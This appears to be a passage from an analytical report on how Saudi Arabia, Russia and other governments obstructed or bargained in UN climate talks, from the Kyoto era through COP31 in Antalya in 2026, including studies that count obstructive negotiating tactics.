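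OPEC countries also ran some of the G77's working groups, including the one on aviation. Fuel for international flights and shipping doesn't count towards any country's emissions total, so limits on it need a joint decision. Saudi Arabia blocked proposals for workshops and technical studies on the subject, and objected when the UN agencies for aviation and shipping asked to speak at climate meetings. Depledge and colleagues found that the climate talks made virtually no progress on these fuels in 30 years, although both agencies belatedly adopted their own carbon policies.

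### The 1.5°C report

Saudi Arabia was among the last countries to hold out against the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement, but it did not block the deal. The same conference asked the IPCC for a special report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. When governments met in South Korea in October 2018 to approve its summary, Saudi Arabia and Egypt objected to any mention of NDCs, the national pledges, arguing that they fell outside the report's mandate. After hours of deadlock, the drafters wrote "nationally stated mitigation ambition" instead, and the two countries still recorded their opposition.

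The last day went much as it had in Madrid. More than 180 countries had in effect accepted the text, but the Saudi delegation argued for another two hours. It relented once it was clear the summary would go ahead with a footnote singling it out, according to E&E News' *U.S. 'love affair' with Saudi Arabia delays climate action*.

Two months later, at COP24 in Katowice, Poland, most parties wanted to "welcome" the report, but Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused. In UN usage, to "note" a report is only to acknowledge it, while to "welcome" it implies approval and would have made the report easier to cite in later demands for faster cuts. The Saudi negotiator Ayman Shasly said afterwards that welcoming it would mean "giving legitimacy to some scientific report". Meyer, by then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said in Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia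 and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* that the Saudis invoke uncertainty when they cannot block a text. The four countries prevailed because of the consensus rule, and in its closing decision the conference welcomed only the report's "timely completion".

Three of the four governments owned large oil or gas companies. The fourth, the United States under Donald Trump, did not, but its delegates took the same position.

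### Russia

Russia bargained over the Kyoto Protocol in a way that Saudi Arabia never did. The protocol could take effect only once industrial countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 had ratified it. The United States, which accounted for 36 percent, pulled out in 2001, and the remaining countries could not reach 55 percent without Russia's 17 percent.

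The Kyoto Protocol required little of Russia. It capped Russia's emissions at their 1990 level, and emissions had since fallen steeply with the collapse of Soviet industry, so Russia would have a large surplus of allowances to sell. Vladimir Putin's government nevertheless delayed ratification. At Marrakech in 2001, Russia obtained nearly twice the credit for its forests that other countries had first offered. In May 2004, the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Putin promised at the same summit to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that autumn, and it took effect in February 2005.

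In the previous section's model, Russia's loss L from the treaty was small or negative, and it held out for a payment S before signing. De Pryck and colleagues call Russia a major obstructionist throughout the history of the climate talks, but that is hard to reconcile with Russia's ratification of Kyoto, which brought the treaty into force.

The description fits the later years better. Russia took no target for Kyoto's second period, from 2013 to 2020, and protested when the chair overruled it at Doha in 2012. Its 2015 pledge for the Paris Agreement was to keep emissions in 2030 at 70 to 75 percent of their 1990 level, with a generous allowance for forests. Emissions were already about 30 percent below the 1990 level without counting forests, so the pledge required almost nothing. Russia formally joined the agreement only in 2019. That year it also announced a doctrine that treats the international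 climate agenda as a threat to national security, and it repeated the point in 2021.

Gas exports may explain part of Russia's difference from Saudi Arabia. Gas emits less carbon than coal, so a modest climate treaty could have helped Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, sell more of it. A treaty strict enough to phase out gas as well would reduce the Russian government's revenue.

### The Saudi defence and its silent supporters

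Saudi and other OPEC delegates argue that industrial countries caused most of the warming, and should neither push developing countries into cutting emissions nor leave them with the bill for other countries' cuts. The convention gives them some support, since its principles mention developing countries that would bear a "disproportionate or abnormal burden". An OPEC presentation to a UN climate meeting called the text "clear" after quoting that phrase alongside the two Kyoto articles.

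In an earlier set of slides, OPEC complained that the governments of importing countries took the largest part of the final price of oil in tax. The complaint had some merit, since several rich countries taxed petrol heavily while subsidising coal, which emits more carbon for the same energy. Barnett and colleagues noted that ending coal subsidies and taxing fuels by their carbon content would have cut emissions and reduced the harm to oil exporters.

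The appeal to poverty is weaker, at least when Saudi Arabia makes it. One OPEC delegate told Dessai that other countries wrongly imagined OPEC members to be "filthy rich". GDP per person in 2003 was $448 in Nigeria but $9,327 in Saudi Arabia. The countries that waited longest for adaptation aid were poorer than either or at greater risk from climate change. By 2004, four OPEC members had sent the UN an official report on their climate situation, and only Iran's mentioned response measures.

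Other governments found Saudi obstruction convenient. It drew pressure away from large developing countries that did not want emission targets yet, and Depledge and colleagues write that the United States often benefited from what Saudi delegates won. Those governments avoided the diplomatic damage of obstruction, which seems to have bothered Saudi Arabia very little. Saudi delegates also tended to go quiet when a dispute between the United States and China was already stalling the talks.

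### Bargaining or obstruction

Depledge (2008), in *Striving for No*, examined Saudi Arabia as an obstructer, a delegation that takes part in climate talks in order to prevent a deal. Scholars of international negotiation had mostly assumed that every party wants one. An obstructer can look like a hard bargainer, since both delay, link unrelated issues and ask for too much, but a hard bargainer will settle if offered enough.

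Some Saudi conduct is hard to explain as bargaining. Delegates who wanted their doubts about the science resolved would have gone to Santer's meeting. G77 delegates told Dessai that Saudi Arabia proposed wording it knew others could not accept. Saudi Arabia's silence during other countries' quarrels suggests that delay was itself the goal. But industrial countries never offered serious compensation, so nobody knows whether Saudi Arabia would have taken it and stopped.

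Most of the witnesses were also opponents. Meyer worked for a campaigning organisation, Santer was a party to the quarrel in Madrid, and only two of Dessai's ten interviewees came from an OPEC country's delegation. Their accounts agree, and they match the published meeting summaries where those exist, so there is little doubt about what the Saudi delegates did. But none of the witnesses saw the delegates' instructions. They could infer from the tactics that the Saudi government wanted to protect its oil income, but not whether it cared more about Aramco's dividends or about the taxes and royalties that a private company would also have paid.

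### Who sends the delegates

The link between ownership and negotiating position is easiest to see in who staffed the delegations. The energy ministry, which works closely with Aramco, has always dominated the Saudi delegation. Al-Sabban came from its predecessor, the petroleum ministry. Ali Al-Naimi, who ran Aramco before becoming oil minister in 1995, oversaw climate policy for many years. The 2018 IPCC meeting was meant to be a technical one among scientists, but Shasly was listed there as a consultant to the Saudi agency that supervises the petroleum industry. Kuwait sent officials from its oil ministry, while Nigeria and Indonesia sent people from both their national oil companies and their environment ministries.

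When oil officials write the negotiators' instructions, a government is less likely to hear from the farmers or coastal towns that a warmer climate would hurt. Yet a state can put its oil ministry in charge without owning an oil company. Luomi (2009), in *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar*, attributes the Saudi position to the combination of ownership of the world's largest proven oil reserves and a political order that relies on oil revenue to survive.

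OPEC is a rough test, because in 2003 every member had a national oil company, yet the members still behaved differently. The figures and descriptions below come from Dessai.

| Country | Oil exports as a share of GDP, 2003 | Years of oil left at 2003 output | Conduct in the climate talks up to 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 40% | 73 | Least constructive, according to many delegates |
| Kuwait | 43% | Over 100 | Active supporter of Saudi Arabia |
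| United Arab Emirates | 33% | Over 100 | Supporter of Saudi Arabia |
| Nigeria | 40% | 43 | Emphasised its vulnerability and need to adapt |
| Iran | 19% | 93 | Perhaps the most constructive |
| Indonesia | 5% | 10 | Ratified Kyoto and sought investment under it |

Ownership cannot explain these differences, because all six countries had it. Dependence on oil explains them better. The three Gulf states relied heavily on oil and had decades of it left to sell, while Indonesia was about to become a net importer. Nigeria fits this explanation less well, because its economy depended on oil as heavily as Saudi Arabia's. But agriculture made up more than a third of Nigeria's GDP, compared with about 5 percent of Saudi Arabia's, so Nigeria had much more to lose from climate change.

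## The fight over fossil-fuel language from 2021 to 2026

The Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels, and the 1992 convention mentions them only in passages about countries whose economies depend on producing, exporting or burning them. Since 2021, governments have argued at almost every COP over whether a decision may call for the world to use less coal, oil and gas. Oil exporters have won some of these arguments and lost others. The final texts are public, so anyone can see which wording was adopted.

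### Coal in Glasgow

At COP26 in Glasgow in November 2021, the British presidency's first draft called on countries to speed up the phase-out of coal and fossil-fuel subsidies. The next draft covered only "unabated" coal power, meaning plants that do not capture their carbon dioxide, and only "inefficient" subsidies. In the closing session India, with support from China, asked to replace "phase out" with "phase down" for coal, and the other parties accepted the change rather than lose the whole deal. RELX's *COP30's Global 'Collective Effort'* quotes the agreed wording as "phasedown of unabated coal power and phase-out of inefficient fossil fuel subsidies".

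The last cut to the Glasgow text came from India, which imports most of its oil and generates most of its electricity from coal. The Indian government also owns most of Coal India, which may have influenced its position, but it would have had nearly the same reason to object if the coal had been privately mined. Indian officials also complained that the text singled out coal, which poor countries burn, and left out the oil and gas that rich countries use.

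At COP27 in Egypt a year later, India proposed phasing down all fossil fuels. The EU and many others supported the idea, while Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed it. The parties ended up repeating the Glasgow wording on coal.

### One word in the IPCC's sixth assessment

The same qualifier came up in the IPCC, whose member governments approved a summary on cutting emissions in April 2022 and a final synthesis in March 2023. Saudi delegates pressed for "unabated" before "fossil fuels". Adding it changes the target from the fuels to their emissions, so a country could in principle keep burning oil and gas as long as the carbon dioxide was captured.

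The approved summaries kept both ideas, describing a net-zero energy system as one with much lower fossil-fuel use overall and minimal use of unabated fossil fuels. A footnote sets a demanding standard for abatement, giving the example of a power plant that captures at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide. Under that standard, the word "unabated" is of little help to oil exporters, because most oil is used in cars, trucks, ships and aircraft, where capture is impractical. The word helps them more in COP decisions, which use it without the footnote.

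Britain and the other G7 countries were already promising to act on "unabated" coal in 2021, before the Glasgow conference, so Saudi Arabia did not invent the qualifier.

### Dubai and the "à la carte menu"

More than 100 countries went to COP28 in December 2023 wanting a phase-out of fossil fuels. The host, the United Arab Emirates, owns a large national oil company. Saudi delegates gave speeches that used up most of the time in some meetings and inserted wording that other countries could not accept, according to *Saudi Arabia is a 'wrecking ball' in global climate talks*, a New York Times article republished by The Business Standard. The Saudis finally accepted a call for countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" under heavy pressure from the small island states and the Emirati hosts.

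No earlier COP decision had asked countries to use less oil and gas, but oil exporters got something in return. "Transitioning away" is vaguer than "phase-out", and "in energy systems" leaves out the oil that goes into plastics. Each country decides how to contribute, and carbon capture appears in the same list of efforts.

Days later the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, showed a conference in Riyadh the Dubai deal laid out as a mock French menu and called it a set of "choices that people can pick". The decision lets each country choose its method, but it calls for contributions to every item on the list.

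### Keeping the phrase from being repeated

COP decisions of this kind are not binding, so governments give them weight by repeating them. Alex Rafalowicz, who directs a campaign for a treaty against fossil fuels, told the Times that a single mention signals a direction, and repetition at higher political levels makes it a standard. The consensus rule made repetition hard because Saudi Arabia could keep the Dubai sentence out of any new text, though it could not delete the original without everyone's agreement.

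Five diplomats, none of them named, described a Saudi effort throughout 2024 to keep the phrase out of other international texts. It began at a nuclear energy summit in Brussels in March, where Saudi delegates tried to block any language on an energy transition. They had mixed success in the forums that followed:

| Forum in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| UN conference on small island states, May | The declaration mentioned renewable energy but no move away from fossil fuels |
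| UN Summit of the Future, September | The final pact called for a move away from fossil fuels, over Saudi objections |
| UN biodiversity conference, Colombia | A proposed link between fossil fuels and the loss of species never entered the negotiating text |
| G20 finance talks, Washington | The agreement "recalled" the transition without endorsing it |

The defeat at the Summit of the Future may have helped the Saudis a month later. People who were present told the Times the dispute had been so fierce that few delegates at the biodiversity conference wanted another.

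At COP29 in Baku, Azerbaijan, that November, Saudi delegates raised procedural objections in almost every set of talks. One accused other countries of bad faith and announced that the Saudis would attend no more meetings on decarbonisation that week. Depledge told the Times that American negotiators usually argue their objections, while the Saudi answer is "literally a flat 'no'". The conference ended without agreement on how to carry forward the transition agreed in Dubai. Saudi Arabia and Russia had failed to block the phrase in New York, so *Not so good COP* (Jacobs, 2025) goes too far in claiming that they had kept it out of every international forum since Dubai.

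### The list of opponents in Belém

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, opened COP30 in November 2025 by asking for a "roadmap" setting out how countries might carry out the transition they had agreed to in Dubai. More than 80 countries supported the idea by the middle of the conference, and one draft in the second week contained three versions of it, but all three were later removed. Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* reports talk among negotiators that the roadmap was a red line for countries including Saudi Arabia and Russia. European and Latin American delegates tried softer wording, including a version that avoided both "fossil fuels" and "roadmap", but Jacobs writes that the opponents rejected that as well. The final text contains neither term.

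The supporters then chose the weaker deal. Carbon Brief's *COP30 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Belem* describes how scores of them accepted a promise from the conference president, André Corrêa do Lago, to draw up roadmaps outside the formal talks.

Corrêa do Lago's team had told a closed meeting that consensus was impossible because there were "80 for and 80 against". The climate news site Carbon Brief later obtained the list of opponents and published it in *Revealed* (2025). Brazilian officials had compiled the list informally after a meeting attended by about 50 countries, then expanded it to 84 by adding the members of negotiating groups. Fourteen countries were listed as both supporters and opponents, including Tuvalu and Kiribati, two low-lying island states that belong to more than one negotiating group. Turkey said its inclusion among the opponents was wrong.

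The largest error involved the least developed countries, a bloc with 42 members present in Belém. The list included all 42 as opponents, but the bloc's lead adviser said that it had never blocked a roadmap and that some members had supported one. Removing them would halve the list, though six would return as members of the Arab Group, which opposed the roadmap along with the Like-Minded Developing Countries. These two blocs accounted for about 39 countries on the list. The real number of opponents was probably closer to 40 or 50 than to 80, and some governments within the two blocs were unenthusiastic about the fight or absent from it.

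The presidency's report of 80 objectors made a practical difference. A conference president can consider overruling three or four objectors, as the Mexican conference president overruled Bolivia in Cancún, but nobody would try to overrule 80. The inflated count made Saudi and Russian opposition look like half of an evenly divided conference.

Africa's position was also unclear. The Tanzanian chair of the African Group told a closed meeting that all 54 members sided with the Arab Group. Several African governments told the Guardian that this was untrue, and the newspaper pointed out that Tanzania has a gas deal with Saudi Arabia.

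### Consumers on the same side

WRI's *COP30 outcomes next steps* attributes the loss of the roadmaps to petrostates. That leaves out India, which chaired the Like-Minded Developing Countries in Belém, and China, which belongs to the same bloc. Accounts of their roles differ. Jacobs lists both with Saudi Arabia and Russia among the countries that tried to keep fossil fuels out of the text, and a French minister named India among the biggest blockers. The Guardian reported that India did not object in the end and that China indicated it would not stand in the way. India itself said it could accept a mention of the transition but not a single pathway for every country.

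The theory of asset owners does not predict this well. India and China import most of their crude oil, so they would pay less for it if global demand fell. Jacobs points out that both have been buying Russian oil and gas at a discount since 2022, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Moscow but little reason to want high demand. Coal is a better explanation, since both countries burn a lot of it and a text about "fossil fuels" covers it. A senior Chinese delegate said the transition would be easier to accept if the text focused on adopting renewable energy instead. China makes most of the world's solar panels, so it would also profit from that emphasis.

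Money mattered to many of the others. Brandon Wu of the charity ActionAid USA argued that much of Africa was uncomfortable with the roadmap because rich countries were offering too little finance with it, and that it was irresponsible to call these governments blockers. The need for finance also helped hold together the Arab Group, which includes Lebanon, Yemen and Somalia, countries with more to fear from drought and war than from a fall in the oil price. Negotiators interviewed for the Arab Reform Initiative's *A MENA Agenda for COP30* said that differences between oil producers and other members had not weakened the group. Saudi Arabia coordinated it around shared demands for adaptation aid and climate finance, which gave members a reason to stay together while those demands were unmet.

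The roadmap's supporters also did less than they might have. RELX notes that the EU made the roadmap a main aim only halfway through the conference, and two EU members, Poland and Italy, never joined the supporters. Norway, Brazil, Mexico and Colombia did join, although all four have state-controlled oil companies.

### Antalya

Saudi Arabia had new reasons to resist by the time COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. A regional war since February had disrupted shipping and damaged the kingdom's oil infrastructure. The International Monetary Fund expected the Saudi economy to shrink by 3.3 percent that year, according to an AFP story in Muser Press, *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026). The war had also hit tourism and aviation, two industries meant to replace oil, and an analyst at the Arab Gulf States Institute told AFP that the kingdom would now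 rely on oil exports more heavily and for longer. Niu Song, a Middle East scholar in Shanghai, made a similar argument in Qian's *17年来首次！COP31无果而终* (2026). The United States, which had often worked with China to broker compromises at earlier COPs, sent no delegation.

Turkey presided over COP31 and Australia ran the negotiations. Their first draft of a political agreement, the "Antalya pact", mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. Later drafts dropped the reference, and the last one only recalled the Dubai agreement without saying what it was about, as Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) reports. Das's *COP31 ends with no major deal* (2026) says the final draft included goals of raising electricity to 35 percent of the world's final energy use and expanding carbon capture to the scale of billions of tonnes, both by 2035. The European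 Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) adds that the oil exporters would not let the electricity target refer to "clean energy".

*Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026), a Reuters story published by MarineLink, reports that Saudi Arabia insisted throughout the second week of talks that the text not mention fossil fuels and that it promote carbon capture. One Asian delegate said the Saudis presented these demands as existential, a term Colgan, Green and Hale also use.

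The EU became less flexible as well. Its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said on the Saturday that there would be a good deal or no deal. Germany brought together island states and other allies to write a letter insisting that any agreement mention the transition. Around 130 countries backed the letter. That night, delegates saw Saudi, Chinese and Russian officials going in and out of the presidency's offices while other groups struggled to get a meeting. The Turkish presidency denied favouring anyone.

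The text released early on Sunday, 22 November, still did not mention fossil fuels. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The Turkish president of the conference, Murat Kurum, then announced that there was no agreement and he would not propose another text. It was the longest COP ever and the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overall political deal. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, said that "some oil states" had hijacked the conference.

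Third World Network, which follows the talks from the perspective of developing countries, blames the EU instead. According to its account, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), many developing countries disliked the pact, mostly because it offered so little money, but were ready to adopt it. The EU threatened to walk out unless it got its wording, and a European minister took a "threatening tone" with one developing country. One delegate called the EU hypocritical for demanding a fossil-fuel transition while buying more gas from Africa.

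Chatterjee and Kung also dispute the figure of 130. They write that more than 100 countries, including the Like-Minded Developing Countries, the Arab Group, the African Group and parts of other blocs, did not support the EU's demand. With 198 parties, both counts can be right only if more than 30 countries were on both sides. This may be partly because the counts concern different demands. The letter in the Reuters story asked for a mention of the transition, whereas Chatterjee and Kung describe a demand for Brazil's roadmap, and a government could easily want the mention without the roadmap. But they also describe the African Group as taking a single position, which it had not done in Belém, and their account of the closed meetings relies on unnamed sources, as does much of Reuters' account.

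Saudi Arabia was not isolated, in any case. Outlook India's *COP31 Stalls* (2026) lists India among the countries that resisted putting the pledge back.

### Who obstructed?

If obstruction means preventing an agreement, the EU and its allies obstructed in Antalya. Saudi Arabia was apparently content to accept the pact, since the final draft gave it most of what it wanted. Depledge's distinction between an obstructer and a hard bargainer does not help much either. Both sides were bargaining, since each had a text it would have signed, and each preferred no deal to the other's text.

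The EU wanted to repeat a sentence that every party, including Saudi Arabia, had accepted in Dubai three years earlier. Saudi Arabia wanted the parties to stop using it. The Saudi position was therefore a retreat from the Dubai decision, regardless of who stopped the pact on the last day.

A failed conference also leaves old decisions in place. The British government's *COP31 Outcomes* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026) says that accepting the pact could have undermined the Paris goals, and that "what has previously been agreed is still agreed". If the EU had accepted a pact that promoted carbon capture and left out fossil fuels, later negotiators could have cited it as the newest consensus. The original headline of Euronews' *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026) suggests that some observers therefore found the collapse encouraging.

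The refusal hurt poor countries more than the EU, because the pact's ambition to triple money for their adaptation was lost with the rest of it. That ambition was already weak. An earlier draft had specified at least $120 billion a year by 2035, but the final version gave no figure or baseline. Chatterjee and Kung attribute the weak results on finance to resistance from developed countries. The governments that wanted strong language on oil weakened the text on finance, much as they had resisted earlier claims for adaptation aid. "Obstructionist" fairly describes Saudi conduct on fossil-fuel language since 2023, but it also describes the EU's conduct on finance at least some of the time.

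### How much the oil exporters changed

Petrostates' influence varied widely between conferences. It was small in Glasgow, because the fight was about coal, and India and China settled it. In Dubai, petrostates probably turned a phase-out into a "transition", but they could not keep fossil fuels out of the decision. They kept fossil fuels out in Belém and Antalya, and negotiators from several continents told Reuters that Saudi resistance was the main reason for the collapse in Antalya.

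Ownership cannot explain why the Saudi government gave way in 2023 and held firm in 2025 and 2026, since it controlled nearly all of Aramco throughout. Dependence on oil income, at least as budgets measure it, cannot explain the change either, because oil's share of government revenue fell between 2024 and 2026. But the outlook for other income had worsened, and so had the diplomatic conditions for a strong text. The host in Dubai was a fellow oil producer that wanted the talks to succeed, and the United States attended, as it did not in Antalya. In terms of the earlier model, obstruction had come to have fewer drawbacks and a better chance of working.

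Without Saudi Arabia, Russia and their closest allies, the parties in Belém and Antalya would probably have repeated the Dubai phrase. India had said it could accept a mention, and China seemed unwilling to block one alone. A roadmap with dates and targets would have been much harder to get. India objected to a common pathway, many African governments wanted finance first, and rich countries were not offering enough to change their minds.

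Adopting all the proposed wording would have had little direct effect, because none of the proposals for a roadmap would have obliged any government to close a coal mine or an oil well. The British government estimates that countries' current commitments put the world on course for 2.6 to 2.7°C of warming.

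## Counting acts of obstruction

A count of obstructive acts over several years gives a better idea of what a delegation routinely does than attendees' memories of dramatic nights at climate talks, such as those in Madrid and Antalya. If the count covers several countries, it can also show whether governments that own oil companies obstruct more than others.

### Forty-five Saudi acts

*Where You Stand Depends on What You Sell* (Flisnes, 2019) counts Saudi Arabia's acts of obstruction. It was a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, and the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO published it as a report. It uses the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent reporting service whose writers sit in on UN environmental talks and summarise who said what. Flisnes searched the bulletins from 2012 to 2018 for the seven tactics that Depledge had identified in 2008, and found 45 Saudi acts.

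| Tactic | What the delegates do | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel progress | Refuse to move on one subject until another has moved as far | 11 |
| Postponement | Push a decision to a later meeting | 10 |
| Repetition | Make the same point again, often under a different agenda item | 8 |
| Procedural blockage | Use disputes over rules, mandates or agendas to hold up the substance | 8 |
| Holding out | Keep objecting after nearly everyone else has agreed | 5 |
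| Exploiting alliances | Work through a larger group, such as the G77 | 2 |
| Refusal to negotiate | Decline to discuss a subject at all | 1 |

Parallel progress and postponement made up nearly half of the total, and a delegate can use either without openly opposing a climate agreement. Outright refusal was rare. Saudi delegates seem to have become blunter since then. In Baku in 2024, they announced that they would skip the week's remaining meetings on decarbonisation.

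Four subjects account for 35 of the 45 acts: climate science (11), the balance between adaptation and cutting emissions (10), response measures (9), and fuel for international aviation and shipping (5). All four have some connection to oil sales. For example, strong scientific findings support calls for faster cuts, and a demand for equal progress on adaptation can delay talks on emissions. None of these motives depends on the state owning Aramco, and the title *Where You Stand Depends on What You Sell* also refers to what a country sells, not to who owns the seller.

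Twenty-two of the acts date from 2012 to 2015, when governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement, and 23 from 2016 to 2018, when they were writing its rules. Since the second period was a year shorter, the yearly average rose from 5.5 to 7.7. With so few acts, that increase could be due to chance, but the Saudi delegation clearly kept obstructing after the agreement was reached. Rules on reporting and review affect how much pressure a government will face later, so they were worth contesting too.

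The yearly figures from 2012 to 2018 were 5, 2, 5, 10, 9, 4 and 10. In the two quietest years, 2013 and 2017, other countries were already slowing the talks. In June 2013 Russia, Ukraine and Belarus kept one of the permanent negotiating bodies from adopting an agenda throughout its two-week session, in protest at the way the chair had overruled them in Doha. In 2017 a dispute over what rich countries had promised to do before 2020 took up much of the first week of COP23.

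The low counts fit the Saudi habit of going quiet when others were already causing delay, although two years are weak evidence. The number of meetings probably mattered too. Negotiators held five sessions in 2015 and only two in 2017, but they also held only two in 2016, when Flisnes found nine acts.

### How much the count can show

Deciding whether a speech is repetition or just emphasis takes judgment, and Flisnes coded the bulletins alone, so there is no way to know how often another reader would have disagreed.

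The bulletins also mainly cover what delegates do in open meetings. Much of the hard bargaining happens in closed meetings, including the G77's. That may be why exploiting alliances appears only twice, although the delegates Dessai interviewed for the earlier period considered it a large part of OPEC's method.

Each act counts as one, whatever its effect. The refusal in Katowice to "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5°C report counts the same as a repeated speech that changed nothing. Three other governments also took part in the refusal, so it was not a purely Saudi act.

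The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison country. Saudi Arabia's 45 acts in seven years would seem less unusual if India had committed 60, or if Norway had committed 40. The method also leans towards finding obstruction, because Depledge derived the seven tactics from Saudi conduct and Flisnes starts from the premise that some countries negotiate with no intention of seeing the talks succeed. The study is good evidence of how Saudi Arabia obstructed and on which subjects, but it can't show that Saudi Arabia obstructed more than other countries or that owning Aramco was the reason.

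### Response measures on the agenda

Meeting agendas allow a count that doesn't require anyone to judge a delegate's motives. Allan and Bhandary (2024), in *What's on the Agenda?*, collected 218 agendas from all the UNFCCC's negotiating bodies between 1995 and 2019 and sorted their 4,783 entries by subject. Three people did the coding, and one of the project leaders checked all of it. Almost half of the entries were procedural, such as the election of officers. These were the leading subjects among the rest, with adaptation and loss and damage added for comparison:

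| Subject | Appearances on agendas | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (national reporting) | 538 | 1995 |
| Mitigation (cutting emissions) | 534 | 1995 |
| Finance | 266 | 1995 |
| Response measures | 224 | 1997 |
| Adaptation | 116 | 1999 |
| Loss and damage | 28 | 2011 |

Response measures came fourth, with about 9 percent of the substantive entries, nearly twice as many as adaptation. Part of the gap exists because Allan and Bhandary coded the Adaptation Fund's 41 appearances as finance. Counting them as adaptation would raise its total to 157, still well below the 224 for response measures.

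The oil exporters owed much of this to treaty wording they had won. A new agenda item needs every party's agreement, but a treaty article or earlier decision can require a body to take up a subject. The promises OPEC obtained in 1992 and 1997 could therefore keep producing agenda items for decades.

An agenda does not show how long delegates spent on an item or whether they argued about it. An item that the COP passes to a subsidiary body counts twice, and a routine report counts as much as a bitter dispute. Fuel for aviation and shipping appeared 38 times, more than any other mitigation item, yet the talks have produced no substantive document on it since 2005. A high count can mean that governments care about a subject or that somebody is blocking agreement on it.

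### Rich countries and the bill for damage

In 1991 the Pacific island state of Vanuatu proposed that wealthy countries pay for the damage caused by rising seas. Governments did not agree to set up a fund for such "loss and damage" until 2022. *Tactical Opposition* (Falzon, Shaia and colleagues, 2023) uses documents, interviews and observation of the talks to study why it took so long. It divides the three decades into four periods and identifies fourteen tactics that countries used to delay funding.

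De Pryck and colleagues sort these tactics into four groups:

- limiting the scope of an issue, for instance by keeping it off the agenda
- reducing transparency, for instance by hindering the collection of information
- manipulating language, for instance by supporting ambiguous text
- promoting solutions that change little, such as further discussion in place of a decision

Saudi delegates have done several of these things, but here the obstructers were mostly rich countries. The Climate Social Science Network, a group of scholars based at Brown University, published an earlier briefing on the same history. The briefing, CSSN (2023), concludes that countries in the Global North, particularly the United States, repeatedly prevented the funds from being created. In the negotiations for the 1992 convention, the American position was "No on targets, no on money", according to Carbon Brief's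 *Timeline*. For decades afterwards, American negotiators kept any reference to liability or compensation for climate damage out of the decisions.

The dispute extended to single words in IPCC summaries, as did the Saudi campaign for "unabated". The United States, Canada and several EU countries kept "loss and damage" out of earlier summaries, arguing that the term was political and undefined. Governments accepted "losses and damages" in the sixth assessment, partly because its authors had distinguished the plural, meaning physical harm, from the political debate. Several governments then asked for the same change in the underlying report, and several chapters of the final version include it.

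The United States has emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country and could expect the largest bill if liability became law. That gave it an obvious financial motive to obstruct, unrelated to owning an oil company. Ownership may still have had an effect in Saudi Arabia, but obstruction alone is not a sign of it.

### Fourteen tactics for any country

The Climate Social Science Network's *Climate Obstruction in the UNFCCC* (2025), by Sarah Thompson and Benjamin Kaplan Weinger, later set out a broader list for use on any subject in the talks. It also has fourteen tactics, though a different fourteen. The list combines the work on loss and damage with De Pryck and colleagues' review and with research on the arguments people use to justify delay. The tactics are ordered roughly from most to least open.

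| Tactic | What it involves | Example in the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Outright rejection | Blocking text or refusing to take part | Vetoes on mentioning fossil fuels |
| Denying credibility | Casting doubt on the science | Weaker wording on UN weather agency reports |
| Strategic pessimism | Claiming that change is impossible | Developed countries pleading tight budgets at COP29 |
| Redirecting responsibility | Saying that others should act first | Countries leaving the climate treaties |
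| Agenda manipulation | Excluding issues or holding them hostage | Loss and damage left off agendas |
| Eroding accountability | Blocking reports and data | No tracking of the Dubai transition |
| Diverting attention | Raising other worthy causes | Developed countries pointing to private money |
| Non-transformative solutions | Offering technology or voluntary steps instead of rules | Reliance on carbon capture |
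| Procedural delay | Using up time | Long speeches and translation complaints |
| Concept manipulation | Diluting or reopening definitions | Vague wording to avoid liability |
| Reducing transparency | Restricting who can follow the talks | Closed or simultaneous meetings |
| Venue shifting | Moving an issue elsewhere | Developed countries saying finance was already covered |
| Confining scope | Defining an issue narrowly | Developed countries keeping adaptation technical |
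| Perfectionism or pragmatism traps | Demanding a flawless policy, or settling for what seems feasible | Thousands of options for measuring adaptation |

Six of the fourteen examples concern finance or loss and damage, and three concern fossil fuels. Developed countries as a group are blamed in four examples, each time over finance, and no example names Saudi Arabia. But De Pryck and colleagues trace the argument quoted for the first tactic, that the convention is "not an energy treaty", mainly to Saudi delegates.

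The list can help a delegate recognise a manoeuvre, but it would make a poor basis for a count. Insisting on a perfect policy and accepting whatever seems achievable are both on the list, so a determined coder could include almost any government's position. The EU's rejection of the Antalya pact would count as outright rejection, and Brazil's decision to draw up fossil-fuel roadmaps outside the formal talks as venue shifting, although both wanted stronger language on fossil fuels. CSSN acknowledges that what looks like progress in one context can look like obstruction in another.

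### Comparing countries

The Climate Action Network's "Fossil of the Day" awards allow a crude comparison between countries. At each COP, campaigners give them to the governments they think do the most to hold back the talks. De Pryck and colleagues' table of the awards from COP21 in 2015 to COP28 in 2023 lists the United States at seven of the eight conferences, Norway at five and Saudi Arabia at four, or five if an award to the whole Arab Group at COP23 is counted.

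Nobody who follows the talks would conclude that Norway obstructs as much as Saudi Arabia. The network tends to choose governments it thinks it can embarrass, so the awards partly measure how sensitive governments are to criticism. They still reflect a real pattern, since De Pryck and colleagues conclude that most major emitters have at times taken positions that could qualify as obstructive.

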